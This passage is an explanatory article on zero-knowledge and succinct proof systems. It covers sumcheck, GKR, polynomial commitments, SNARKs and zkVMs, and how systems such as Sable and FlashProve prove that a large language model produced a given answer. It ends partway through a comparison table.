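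*Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023) presents a version in which the verifier picks only one random number r and uses the vector (1, r, r², …). Each entry of D times this vector is then a polynomial in r. If the table has n columns, the polynomial has degree at most n − 1, so unless it is the zero polynomial, it is zero for at most n − 1 values of r. The chance of missing an error is therefore at most (n − 1)/p.

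It follows that two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points, and nearly every modern proof system depends on this fact. Consider the lists (2, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 0), which differ in one place out of three. Read them as the polynomials 2 + x + x² and 2 + x, and evaluate both at every point of the field with p = 11:

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
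| 2 + x + x² | 2 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 + x | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The two rows agree only at x = 0. A verifier who compared one random entry would miss the difference two times in three with the original lists, but only one time in eleven with the longer lists. In a large field, changing a single number in the original list alters almost every entry of the longer one.

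### The sumcheck protocol

In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a way to check an enormous sum by evaluating a polynomial once. The sum adds up a polynomial g over every combination of zeros and ones for its variables. Thaler works through the example

g(a, b, c) = 2a³ + ac + bc

which has eight such combinations. Its values are 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 2 and 4, so the sum is 12. The prover wants to convince a verifier who does not want to add them up.

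In the first round, the prover replaces a with an unknown X and adds up the four combinations of b and c:

2X³ + (2X³ + X) + 2X³ + (2X³ + X + 1) = 8X³ + 2X + 1

The verifier checks that this polynomial's values at 0 and 1, which are 1 and 11, add up to 12. The polynomial could still be wrong, so the verifier picks a random number, say 2, and evaluates the polynomial there, getting 69. The prover must now show that g(2, b, c) adds up to 69 over the four combinations of b and c. This is the original problem with one fewer variable, and the two parties repeat the procedure until no variables remain.

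| Round | Prover's polynomial | Verifier's check | Random challenge | Value at the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8X³ + 2X + 1 | 1 + 11 = 12 | 2 | 69 |
| 2 | 34 + X | 34 + 35 = 69 | 3 | 37 |
| 3 | 16 + 5X | 16 + 21 = 37 | 6 | 46 |

Finally, the verifier directly computes g(2, 3, 6) = 16 + 12 + 18 = 46. This matches the last value, so the verifier accepts. A real system does the same arithmetic in a finite field. With p = 101, none of these results would change.

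Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 13. The correct first polynomial would fail the first check because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 12, so the prover has to send a different one. It could send 8X³ + 3X + 1, whose values 1 and 12 add up to 13. At the challenge 2, this polynomial equals 71 instead of the true 69, so the prover must now justify another false sum. It sends 35 + X, which passes the next check, but at the challenge 3 this equals 38 instead of 37. It then sends 16 + 6X, which also passes, and at the challenge 6 this equals 52. The verifier computes g(2, 3, 6), gets 46 instead of 52, and rejects the claim.

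The prover could have escaped only if a challenge had landed on a point where its false polynomial agreed with the true one. The remaining claim would then have been true, and honest answers would have passed every later check. Until that happens, each false claim forces another false polynomial, and the last one has to match g itself. If g has degree at most d in each variable, each round gives the prover a chance of at most d/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in the field. Over v variables,

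probability of accepting a false sum ≤ v × d / |F|

In the example, this chance is 9/|F|. According to Thaler, practical systems often use fields with between 2¹²⁸ and 2²⁵⁶ elements. For a field with 2¹²⁸ elements, the chance is about one in 4 × 10³⁷.

The saving grows quickly with the number of variables. A sum over 30 variables has more than a billion terms, but the protocol takes only 30 rounds, and if the degree is 3 the prover sends at most 120 numbers. The prover's work is still roughly proportional to the number of terms.

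Until the last step, the verifier needs to know only the degree of g. It can therefore run the protocol without knowing g itself, as long as it can later obtain one trustworthy value of g.

### From a sum to a circuit

Few computations are a single sum, but a compiler can turn any program with a bounded running time into a circuit of additions and multiplications. These operations can also express logic. If y and z are each 0 or 1, "y and z" is yz, "y or z" is y + z − yz, and "not y" is 1 − y. In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum published the GKR protocol, which applies sumcheck to such a circuit one layer at a time, from the output back to the input.

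Thaler gives a small circuit whose inputs are 3, 2, 3 and 1. The four gates in its middle layer square the first input, square the second, multiply the second by the third, and square the fourth, which gives 9, 4, 6 and 1. The output layer multiplies these in pairs and gives 36 and 6.

To check the outputs, the two parties treat each layer as a polynomial. If 00, 01, 10 and 11 label the four middle gates, the polynomial

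W₁(X, Y) = 9 − 3X − 5Y

takes the values 9, 4, 6 and 1 at those labels. It also has values everywhere else, such as −10 at (3, 2). The outputs give W₀(X) = 36 − 30X, which is 36 at 0 and 6 at 1. The verifier picks a random point, say 2, and computes W₀(2) = −24 from the outputs that the prover has claimed. A prover who had claimed 35 instead of 36 would have committed itself to −23.

The verifier now has to find out whether −24 is right without computing the middle layer. The value of any gate depends on two gates below it, so the layers obey the equation

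W₀(z) = sum over all pairs (b, c) of [add(z, b, c) × (W₁(b) + W₁(c)) + mult(z, b, c) × W₁(b) × W₁(c)]

The polynomials add and mult describe the wiring. When z, b and c are gate labels, mult is 1 if gate z multiplies the outputs of gates b and c and 0 otherwise, and add does the same for addition. In the example, only two of the 16 pairs of b and c contribute, giving (1 − 2) × 9 × 4 + 2 × 6 × 1 = −24. The formula's right-hand side is a sum over zeros and ones, so the prover can prove its value with sumcheck.

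To finish sumcheck, the verifier needs the values of W₁ at two random points, which it does not know. The prover supplies them, along with a polynomial that gives the values of W₁ along the straight line through the two points. The verifier then picks a random point on that line, which reduces the claim about the output to a single claim about the middle layer. The same steps reduce that claim to one about the input layer, which the verifier can check by itself because it has the inputs.

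The verifier picks its random points from the whole field, so they are almost never the labels of gates. Checking one random gate in each layer would usually miss a single false value, but that value changes the layer's polynomial at almost every point in the field. For example, if the prover changed the third middle gate from 6 to 7, the polynomial would change by X(1 − Y), which is zero only where X = 0 or Y = 1.

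For a circuit with 20 layers of about a million (2²⁰) gates each, sumcheck takes 40 rounds per layer, because a pair of labels has 40 binary digits. In each layer, the prover sends three numbers per round and at most 21 more for the polynomial for the line. That totals about 2,800 numbers, or 45 kilobytes, for a computation of 21 million steps. The verifier also has to evaluate add and mult at a random point in each layer, which is quick only if the wiring follows a regular pattern.

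### Committing to a polynomial

GKR still requires the verifier to read the whole input at the end, which doesn't work when the input includes hundreds of gigabytes of model weights that the prover wants to keep secret. With a polynomial commitment, the verifier never has to read the data. The prover sends a short value that fixes a polynomial encoding the input, and can later prove the polynomial's value at any point the verifier chooses.

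An ordinary Merkle tree cannot by itself prove the polynomial's value at the random point, because it opens only the entries that the prover put in, and that point is almost never one of them. Many schemes therefore rely on the fact that if p(z) = v, then p(X) − v is divisible by X − z. For example, p(X) = X² + 1 has the value 10 at X = 3, and (X² − 9)/(X − 3) = X + 3. If the prover falsely claimed the value 11, it would have to divide X² − 10 by X − 3, which leaves a remainder. To prove a value, the prover shows that the quotient q(X) = (p(X) − v)/(X − z) is a polynomial.

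The KZG scheme does this with a secret number s. A setup procedure first publishes s, s², s³ and so on in disguised form, as points on an elliptic curve. From these, anyone can calculate a disguised p(s) without learning s, and this single point is the commitment. To prove that p(z) = v, the prover sends a disguised q(s). The verifier then uses a pairing, an operation that can check one multiplication of disguised numbers, to test whether p(s) − v = q(s) × (s − z). Anyone who knew s could forge proofs. Projects therefore have many people create s jointly, so it stays secret as long as at least one of them deletes their part.

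FRI, the best-known hash-based method, has no secret. The prover evaluates the polynomial at many more points than it has coefficients and puts the values into a Merkle tree. It then has to show that these values really come from a polynomial of low degree, which it does by repeatedly halving the polynomial. Take

f(X) = 3 + 5X + 2X² + 7X³

The even powers of f(X) = 3 + 5X + 2X² + 7X³ give 3 + 2Y and the odd powers give 5 + 7Y, where Y stands for X². The verifier sends a random number, say 2, and the prover combines the halves into 3 + 2Y + 2(5 + 7Y) = 13 + 16Y and commits to that as well. To check the step at one point, the verifier asks for f(1) = 17 and f(−1) = −7. Half their sum is 5 and half their difference is 12, and 5 + 2 × 12 = 29, the new polynomial's value at 1. Twenty halvings reduce a polynomial with a million coefficients to a single number. If the prover's first list is far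 from every low-degree polynomial, random spot checks will probably detect this, and the designer chooses how many to make.

Commitments also remove the need to go through a circuit layer by layer. The prover can commit to all the intermediate values at once and show that every gate satisfies its equation, which has the form "something equals zero". The verifier gives each equation its own random weight and uses sumcheck to check that the weighted sum is zero. The random weights make it very unlikely that errors cancel, as an error of +1 in one equation and −1 in another would in a plain sum. According to Solberg's *Sable* (2026), the SNARKs Spartan and HyperPlonk both use this method, called a zerocheck.

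Using a commitment weakens soundness slightly. Sumcheck and GKR remain sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. With a commitment, convincing proofs of false claims exist, but a prover would have to break the cryptography to find one. Researchers call such a system an argument, to distinguish it from a proof in the strict sense.

### Removing the conversation

Sumcheck convinces only the verifier who takes part, because someone who reads the messages later cannot tell whether the challenges were random or agreed on beforehand. The verifier must also be online during the exchange. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed replacing the verifier's challenges with the output of a hash function. The prover hashes the claim and everything it has sent so far and uses the result as the next challenge. It can then save all its messages in one file, and anyone can recompute the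 hashes and check the file at any time.

The challenge has to depend on the message just before it. Suppose a prover in the earlier example wants to claim the false sum 13 and knows in advance that the first challenge will be 2. It can send 8X³ − X² + 4X + 1. Its values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 12, which add up to 13, and its value at 2 is 69, as in the honest run. From there the prover can answer truthfully, and the verifier will accept. With Fiat–Shamir, any change to the polynomial also changes the challenge, so the prover can find a false polynomial that works with its challenge only by trial and error.

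In a live conversation with an error probability of 2⁻⁶⁰, a cheat who made one attempt per second would need more than 30 years to make a billion attempts, and would still have only about a one-in-a-billion chance of success. Against a hash function, however, the cheat can make attempts privately at a computer's speed, and 2⁶⁰ attempts are feasible. Thaler notes that in 2020 nearly 2⁶⁴ evaluations of an older hash function cost about $45,000 on GPUs. The usual recommendation for proofs without a conversation is therefore 100 or 128 "bits of security", meaning that a forger would need about 2¹⁰⁰ or 2¹²⁸ steps.

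Combining an interactive proof, a polynomial commitment and the Fiat–Shamir transform produces a SNARK, or "succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge". Most current SNARKs are built this way.

Sumcheck on its own is not zero-knowledge, because its messages reveal something about the data (ZKProof, 2020). Designers make it zero-knowledge by hiding the messages behind commitments or by mixing in random polynomials that mask the real ones. Some systems skip this step to save time, so a product with "zk" in its name may prove that a result is correct without keeping anything secret.

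### Pairings or hashes

In practice, SNARKs differ most in the kind of commitment they use. One large family, which includes Groth16 and the usual form of PLONK, uses pairings on elliptic curves. Another uses only hash functions, and its best-known members are STARKs (scalable transparent arguments of knowledge).

| | Pairing-based SNARKs | Hash-based proofs (STARKs) |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Needs a secret that the participants must destroy; Groth16 needs a new one for every circuit | No secret |
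| Proof size | Often under 1 kilobyte | Often hundreds of kilobytes |
| Prover's work | Slow arithmetic on numbers of about 256 bits | Hashing and fast arithmetic, often on 31-bit numbers |
| Assumption | Certain problems on elliptic curves are hard, which would fail against a large quantum computer | The hash function is secure, which quantum computers should threaten much less |

Groth16 proofs are small because they consist of just three points on a curve. A hash-based proof is much larger because it has to contain the opened entries and their Merkle paths for dozens of spot checks. But hash-based proofs can use 31-bit numbers, which fit in one machine word, so a processor can multiply two of them in very few steps.

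In *A Unified Framework for Contract-Validated Benchmarking of Zero-Knowledge Proving Systems*, Hulek, Peresini and Homoliak (2026) ran systems from several families on the same six main tasks and found that no family was best on every measure. With eight processor cores, the hash-based Plonky3 and Winterfell had the lowest proving times and memory use overall. Groth16 and ICICLE produced proofs of less than a kilobyte.

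Developers often combine the two by making a large hash-based proof quickly, then using Groth16 to prove that a verifier would have accepted it. This works because checking a proof is itself a computation. The final user receives only the small Groth16 proof. Succinct's SP1 system offers this kind of wrapping with either Groth16 or PLONK, according to *zk-X509* (2026). But wrapping brings back the secret setup and the weaker assumption, and Hulek and colleagues found that it added a lot of work for the prover.

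A system can also use sumcheck with either kind of commitment. Jolt, built by the cryptography group at the investment firm a16z, combines sumcheck with elliptic curves and produces proofs of about 50 kilobytes. According to a16z crypto's *FAQ on Jolt's initial implementation*, SP1's FRI-based proofs were at least 500 kilobytes at the settings then in use, unless SP1 also proved that its own verifier had run correctly, as just described.

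### Proving ordinary programs

Writing a computation as equations by hand is slow and easy to get wrong. A zkVM (zero-knowledge virtual machine) spares developers this work by proving the steps of a processor. As *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) describes, the developer writes a program in an ordinary language, almost always Rust, and compiles it with an ordinary compiler. The compiler usually translates the program into instructions from RISC-V, an open standard for a processor's basic instructions. The zkVM's designers write equations for each instruction once, and the same equations work for every program.

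The zkVM first runs the program and records the contents of its registers and memory at every step, in a table called the execution trace. It then proves that each row of the table follows from the earlier ones. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) gives the rule for an "add" instruction on 32-bit numbers:

result = first input + second input (mod 2³²)

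A field wraps around at p, not at 2³², so the designer has to express this rule in field arithmetic. One way is to let the prover supply an extra number k and require that

first input + second input = result + 2³² × k
k × (k − 1) = 0

The second equation forces k to be 0 or 1. For 4,294,967,295 + 2, k is 1 and the result is 1. The prover must also show that the result lies between 0 and 2³² − 1. Otherwise it could add 2 and 3, set k to 1 and claim that the answer is 5 − 2³². Provers often do this with a lookup, which is a proof that a number appears in a fixed table of allowed values. In a 31-bit field, 32-bit numbers do not fit, so the zkVM must split them into smaller pieces and check each one.

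The processor adds the two numbers in a single step, while the prover has to commit to several values and satisfy several equations. Further equations show that the right instruction came next and that every read from memory returned the value last written there. *SoK* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) divides a zkVM into an instruction set, a virtual machine that organises the trace and its equations, and a proving system. The choice made for each part affects how efficient the others are.

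Some designers chose an instruction set that suits proofs better. Cairo's instructions work directly on elements of a 252-bit field. Each one needs fewer equations than a RISC-V instruction, according to *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025), but Cairo's developers had to build compiler tools from scratch. SP1 and most of its competitors use RISC-V and speed up common operations, such as hashing, with special sets of equations called precompiles. SP1 does not support RISC-V's floating-point instructions, which handle numbers with fractional parts, so programs have to imitate them with whole-number instructions.

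Justin Thaler argues in a16z crypto's *The path to secure and efficient zkVMs* that developers rely too much on precompiles. Someone has to write each one by hand, a mistake in any of them can make the system unsound, and programmers have to change their code to use them. Precompiles also make benchmarks hard to interpret, because adding them along with a GPU can make a system 50 times faster without improving the underlying proof method.

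### How the cost fell

Until the mid-1980s, a mathematical proof was a fixed text that a reader checked line by line. According to lecture notes from MIT, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff then defined zero-knowledge proofs, and a proof could be an exchange in which one party asks random questions and the other answers them. The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem of 1992 shows that anyone can rewrite a proof so that a verifier needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen places. Walfish and Blumberg explain that later refinements reduced this to three bits.

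Walfish and Blumberg estimate that storing the rewritten proofs would have taken more bits than there are atoms in the universe. In 2013, researchers still estimated that implementing the theory directly would take trillions of CPU-years, even for simple computations.

By then several groups had built systems that avoided the direct approach. Some used GKR. Others kept random queries but had the prover commit to the long proof without writing it out, or encrypted the queries so that the prover could not tell which places the verifier was reading. In one test, Walfish and Blumberg multiplied two 128 × 128 tables. Pinocchio's verifier needed about 10 milliseconds per product, whereas computing it locally took 103 milliseconds with exact arithmetic or 3.5 with ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The verifier also had to do some work in advance, so it saved time overall only after thousands of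 products. TinyRAM, a forerunner of today's zkVMs, could prove the steps of a general processor but managed only very short programs. In *State of the Art Report* (2022), Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues had the impression that such tools were still limited to special-purpose uses, mainly because proving took so much computation.

Much of the speedup came from better algorithms. A straightforward GKR prover takes time proportional to the cube of the circuit's size, while newer ones take time roughly proportional to the size itself. Solberg also credits lookups that take less computation and smaller fields, which STARK developers cut from 64 to 31 bits. Much of the demand for short proofs came from blockchains.

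Even so, general-purpose proving still takes a lot of computation. In *The path to secure and efficient zkVMs*, Thaler put the overhead of zkVMs, without precompiles or special hardware, at close to a million times the work of running the program. At that overhead, proving a program that ran for one second would take about 12 days on one processor core. a16z crypto's *Jolt gets a 6× speedup* later reported that Jolt had brought the overhead below 100,000 times, proving more than a million RISC-V instructions per second on 32 cores. At that rate, one second of work by a processor that runs three billion instructions per second would take 50 minutes to prove. Thaler expects mainstream use to require an overhead of about 10,000 times or less.

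Developers usually advertise the time their systems take on many GPUs to prove one block of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, which adds a block every 12 seconds. The figures have improved quickly:

| Date | System | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | SP1 Hypercube | About 160 RTX 4090 GPUs | More than 90% of blocks in real time |
| November 2025 | SP1 Hypercube | 16 RTX 5090 GPUs | 99.7% of blocks in under 12 seconds |
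| July 2026 | OpenVM 2.1 Preview | 4 RTX 5090 GPUs | Average of 5.0 seconds; 99% of blocks within 9.7 seconds |

The figures come from three developers' announcements: Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube* and *SP1 Hypercube Achieves Real Time Proving with 16 GPUs*, and Sun's *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs* (2026). *SP1 Hypercube* put the cost of the first cluster at $300,000 to $400,000. The RTX 5090 is a newer and faster card than the 4090. Sun advises against using the preview version in production, where its predecessor needs twice the hardware.

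The Ethereum Foundation's July 2025 targets for such systems include proofs of at most 300 kibibytes, no secret setup and a time limit of 10 seconds for 99 per cent of blocks (Gold, 2025, *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #1*). OpenVM's preview meets the time limit and keeps its proofs under 300 kilobytes. Its 100 bits of security are below the target of 128, but the foundation accepts that level for the first months of use.

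These speeds are a poor guide to other uses, because an Ethereum block involves very little computation. One block in Succinct's demonstration of May 2025 took more than 600 million RISC-V instructions, according to The Block's *Succinct introduces zkVM ‘SP1 Hypercube,’ claims real-time Ethereum proving*. A laptop could run that many in about a fifth of a second. Thaler notes that proving a year of Ethereum's activity would cost less than a million dollars, while re-running it all takes only about $25 worth of computing.

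A prover built for one kind of computation can be much faster because it does not have to simulate a processor. For very regular computations, such as matrix multiplication, Walfish and Blumberg already reported a prover that took only 10 to 100 times as long as an ordinary program. Solberg's Sable handles only language models, and producing its proofs takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens.

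## Can a large language model's answer be proved?

Researchers can now prove answers from language models with up to 400 billion parameters, although a proof takes tens of times as much computing as the answer. Proving these answers was difficult because the models' arithmetic can give different results on different runs, some of their steps are not polynomials, and the full record of a long request does not fit in a computer's memory.

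### Making the arithmetic exact

Language models normally calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because rounding removes each 0.4 in turn, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A GPU adds thousands of products for each value it computes, in an order that depends on its software and on how many requests it handles at once. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

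A proof requires F(W, x) to have one definite value, so Solberg defines a version of the model for Sable that uses only integers. For example, multiplying a row containing 0.37, −1.2 and 2.5 by 32 and rounding gives 12, −38 and 80. Multiplying by 64 would keep more detail, but 2.5 would become 160, which is outside the range of −127 to 127 that Sable allows for inputs to a matrix product. Integer sums and products are exact, so the order of operations doesn't change the result. The program applies the scale, here 1/32, after adding everything up.

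The integers also have to stay small enough not to wrap around at p. In the field that Sable uses, p is 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1, or about 2.1 billion. The largest sum in the model's matrix products has 32,768 terms of at most 127 × 127 each, so it can't exceed about 529 million. Solberg works out similar limits for every other step.

The provider then has to serve the integer model to its customers. If it serves the ordinary model and tries to prove the integer one afterwards, the two will sometimes disagree, mostly in long texts and when candidate tokens are nearly tied. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, points out that when they disagree, even an honest provider can't produce a proof. Over enough requests, the missing proofs also reveal information about values inside the model that the provider wanted to hide.

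### Lookup tables for the other functions

Sumcheck handles additions and multiplications, but transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, also need exponentials, square roots and divisions. For example, a step called attention scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one. A function called softmax then uses exponentials to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1. Provers replace such functions with tables of precomputed inputs and outputs.

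Sable subtracts each score from the highest one, then looks up the exponential of the negative difference in a table whose values are multiplied by 1,024 and rounded. With scores of 5, 3 and 2, and leaving out some scaling, the differences are 0, 2 and 3, and the table values are 1,024, 139 and 51. Dividing each table value by their sum gives weights of 0.843, 0.114 and 0.042, all within 0.001 of the exact weights.

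The prover must show that everything it looked up is really in the table. Sable uses a method called LogUp. Suppose the table contains 3, 5 and 7, and the prover looked up 3, 5 and 3. It commits to the number of times it used each entry, which is 2, 1 and 0. The verifier then picks a random number Z, and the prover shows that

1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 5) + 1/(Z − 3) = 2/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 5) + 0/(Z − 7)

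If the prover had used 4, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 4), and no set of counts on the right could match it except at a few values of Z. To look up an input u with its output v, the prover combines them into one number, u + βv, where β is random. It proves the two sums with a version of the GKR protocol, so the verifier doesn't have to read the individual lookups.

The method fails if there are too many lookups. In the finite field the proof uses, p copies of the same fraction add up to zero, so a prover could use a false value p times without changing the sum. A 16,384-token request to a model with 32 billion parameters needs about 700 billion lookups, more than 300 times p. Sable therefore splits them into chunks of at most 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) lookups.

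Lookups also check rounding. To divide 1,000 by 64 and round to the nearest integer, the prover supplies the answer 16 and shows that 1,000 + 32 − 64 × 16, which is 8, lies between 0 and 63. An answer of 15 would give 72 and 17 would give −56, so only 16 passes.

### One layer through the prover

Solberg's main example is Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 64 layers that represents each token as a row of 5,120 integers. The table shows what one layer does with 4,096 tokens.

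| Step | What the layer computes | What the prover uses |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization, before attention and again before the feed-forward step | Rescales each row by its typical size | Lookups for a square root and for rounding |
| Queries, keys and values | One matrix product | Sumcheck, then lookups for rounding |
| Attention | 336 million scores between pairs of tokens, their softmax weights and a weighted sum | Sumcheck for the products, a lookup for each exponential |
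| Attention output | One matrix product, added to the original rows | Sumcheck, then lookups for rounding |
| Feed-forward step | Three matrix products and 113 million values of an activation function, a fixed curve that the model applies to single numbers | Sumcheck for the products, a lookup for each activation |

The matrix products account for nearly all of the layer's computation, but proving them takes far fewer operations than computing them. One product in the feed-forward step multiplies a 4,096 × 5,120 table by a 5,120 × 27,648 table, which takes about 580 billion multiplications. To prove it, the prover uses random weights to combine the rows of the first table into a single list of 5,120 numbers, and does the same with the columns of the second. The products of matching entries in the two lists should add up to a value that the verifier already has from the previous step. Sumcheck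 can prove this sum in 13 rounds. The prover's work is roughly proportional to the 163 million entries in the two tables.

Most of the prover's work comes from the values between the products. The prover has to encode and hash these values to commit to them, and also prove the lookups. Softmax alone needs more than 21 billion exponentials across the 64 layers. A request four times as long needs 16 times as many, because the model compares each token with all earlier ones. At 16,384 tokens, the exponentials make up about half of all the lookups, and Solberg estimates that attention as a whole accounts for about half of the work.

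The balance is different in other provers. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) measured six of them in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* and found that no single part of the work dominated. In tests of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), the work of opening the commitment to the fixed weights hardly changed between 64 and 2,048 tokens, while the work on intermediate values grew. The paper also cites a test of one hash-based scheme in which committing to and proving a single polynomial with 268 million coefficients took 463 seconds on a fast server processor. AI chips help less than their speed suggests, because provers did not use the chips' special circuits for low-precision matrix products until very recently.

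The record of the whole computation is also very large. For a 16,384-token request to Qwen2.5-32B, the prover has to commit to about 600 billion numbers, which would fill 2.4 terabytes at four bytes each. Sable never holds more than one layer's record at a time, because it goes through the model twice and recomputes values it would otherwise have to store. As in GKR, the prover works backwards, in this case from the answer to the prompt. *NANOZK* (Wang, 2026) also divides the computation into layers and proves each one separately, so the verifier also has to check that each layer's output is the next layer's input.

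The prover already has the answer, so instead of generating it again token by token, it runs the prompt and the answer through the model together and checks that each token is the one the model would have produced at that position. When tokens are picked partly at random, Sable gives every candidate token an integer weight. If the weights are 6, 3 and 1, a random number from 0 to 9 selects the first token when it is below 6, the second when it is 6, 7 or 8, and the third when it is 9. The random numbers depend on a value that the customer supplies, so the server can't choose them.

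### From GPT-2 to 32 billion parameters

In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang published zkLLM, which combined sumcheck with lookups to prove that models with up to 13 billion parameters had been run correctly. Xia and colleagues report that proving a single pass of the largest model over 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds on one A100 GPU. The proofs were under 200 kilobytes.

Other groups worked on much smaller models. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presented a prover for GPT-2, an early language model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. Like zkLLM, it proved one pass through the model, taking about 22 seconds on a server processor without a GPU. Proving a long answer that way would mean repeating much of the same work for every new token, so later systems proved a whole generated text at once. DeepProve (2026) proved 174 tokens per minute with GPT-2 and 86 with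 the 270-million-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. zkAgent took about 0.3 seconds per generated token with GPT-2.

Sable, which appeared in November 2026, proves all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B for 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one workstation GPU. At public rental prices, this costs about 6.4 cents, or roughly $16 per million tokens. Proving four such requests together takes 253 seconds, while proving a single request with the same total number of tokens takes 398 seconds. The difference is mainly due to attention. The proof covers every generated token, the random choices and the rule for when to stop. Without the stopping rule, a server could cut an answer short and still prove it, because the beginning of a correct answer is also correct output.

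To check the 4,096-token proof, a customer has to download 134.8 mebibytes (about 141 megabytes) and run one processor core for about 19 seconds. For the other two models Solberg tested, checking takes up to 56 seconds and proofs reach 477 mebibytes. Solberg has built the first parts of a system that would produce a much smaller proof by proving that the verifier's check was run correctly.

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and publishing enough of them would reveal the model. Each proof opens a few hundred encoded values from every column of weights. The encoding contains twice as many values as the original column, so anyone who has collected half of the encoded values can calculate the rest. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to recover every weight, which is about 20 days' work for one GPU at the speed above. Sable is therefore meant for models whose weights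 are already public. The customer also needs to see the full input, including any instructions the operator adds. One proof should not cover several customers' requests, because checking it requires all of their prompts.

Even with an open model, the customer must get the commitment from a trustworthy public source, because the server could commit to another model or change the lookup tables. Anyone can recompute the commitment from the published weights. A server can also refuse to answer until a customer's random value leads to an answer its operator wants. Solberg suggests that customers count refusals.

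### The accuracy lost to integers

Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B and the ordinary model rank the same token first at 86.3 per cent of positions in a standard collection of Wikipedia text. The integer version's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, is 8.3 per cent higher. Solberg traces about a third of this gap to using only 8 bits to store each number that attention compares.

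Because the two versions differ at one position in seven, they will soon write different texts. If the differences were independent, fewer than 6 per cent of 20-token passages would match exactly. That probably overstates the problem, because a model's own writing is easier for it to predict than an encyclopedia, and many alternative tokens are just as good. On two newer Qwen3 models, the integer versions scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on a broad knowledge test (MMLU) and within 1.7 points on school mathematics problems (GSM8K). This loss would be small for most users, but a customer who wants the published model's exact output would not get it.

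### FlashProve

FlashProve, also from November 2026, hides the weights, so a company could use it with a secret model. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, according to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026).

The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with about 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture of experts, which means each layer contains many alternative sets of weights and uses only a few of them for any one token. Each token uses about 17 billion parameters, and the prover has to work only on those. The prover loads the weights from the computer's main memory one layer at a time, so a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory is enough.

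*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU. A proof for a 1,024-token request, the longest it supports, is 18.78 megabytes and takes 21 seconds to check on a single processor thread (Pogorelec, 2026). Before FlashProve, only one proof of Maverick existed, and producing it for 1,000 tokens had taken 14.3 hours (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*).

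The speed depends on proving 24 requests together, which takes nearly four minutes. Proving a single request runs at only 17.41 tokens per second (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*), so a customer who urgently needed one proof would wait about a minute.

The provider first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes. Because the commitment hides the weights, it can support only a limited number of proofs, enough for about 16 million requests in batches of 24. One GPU would take almost five years to reach that limit, but a service with a thousand GPUs making proofs would need a new commitment about every two days.

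Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model on eight H100s with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. Song says the comparison is with prefill, when the model reads a whole text at once. Writing an answer token by token takes longer than reading the same number of tokens, so the ratio would probably be lower for requests with long answers. A provider proving every answer would still need many more GPUs for the proofs than for the answers.

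#### What a default proof covers

FlashProve's default proof checks only one token of the answer. Given a sequence of up to 1,024 tokens, it proves which token the model ranks highest as the next one. A batch of 24 sequences therefore yields 24 checked tokens in nearly four minutes, or about one every nine seconds, even though the prover processes 110 tokens per second. An optional setting checks every token of a stored answer, but by a looser standard that does not require each token to be the model's first choice.

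According to Solberg, neither setting checks random sampling, which most chatbots use. FlashProve also accepts an answer that the server has cut short, treating it as complete. Its integer model and the 16-bit version rank different tokens first at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of Wikipedia text and 9.4 per cent in another. The developers did not run the integer model on tests such as MMLU, so the effect on answer quality is less clear than for Sable.

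#### Machine-checked proofs of the protocol

Anthropic's model Claude helped build FlashProve. Because Claude's design choices can be hard to audit, the team stated the main security properties in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The Lean proofs cover completeness, soundness and zero knowledge, and show that a slow verifier written in Lean accepts only claims covered by the soundness theorem. A faster C++ verifier gave the same result as the Lean verifier on every test proof.

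Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working programs all describe the same protocol, so somebody still has to compare them by hand. There is also no formal proof that the prover is correct. This matters less for soundness, since a correct verifier rejects false claims however the prover produced them. But the prover also has to hide the weights, so an error in it could reveal part of them. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress".

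### Why the figures rarely compare

Developers usually quote a single speed for their systems, but the computations behind these speeds differ in almost every respect.

| System | Model | What the time covers | Hardware | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | One pass over 2,048 tokens | A100 GPU | 0.39 |
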